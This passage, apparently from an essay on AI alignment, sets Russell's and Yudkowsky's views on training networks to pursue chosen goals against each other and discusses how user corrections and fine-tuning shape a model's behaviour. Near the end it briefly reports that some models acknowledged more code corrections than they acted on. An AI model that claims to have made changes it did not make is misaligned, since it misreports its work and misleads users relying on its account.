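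Russell and Yudkowsky also disagree about how hard the other step is. Modern deep learning rewards a network's outputs and gradually changes the network. Yudkowsky says nobody knows how to make a network trained this way pursue a chosen thing in the world, whether paperclips or another person's hidden preferences. Russell replies that this is a problem with deep learning, not with AI in general, and that future systems may combine networks with parts that people can program directly.

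Corrections can help with both steps, but in different ways. When the travel assistant's user changes a flight to a train, the assistant learns something about her objective, and a fixed rule makes it act on what it has learned. When engineers fine-tune a language model on her edits, they change its behaviour directly. The model may then write what she likes without having a separate estimate of what she wants, and the proofs about version spaces don't show how it will behave on a task unlike those in the log. The models that acknowledged more corrections to their code than they acted on are a small example of the gap between learning what a user wants and doing it, though in that case the user could at least compare the code with what she had asked for.
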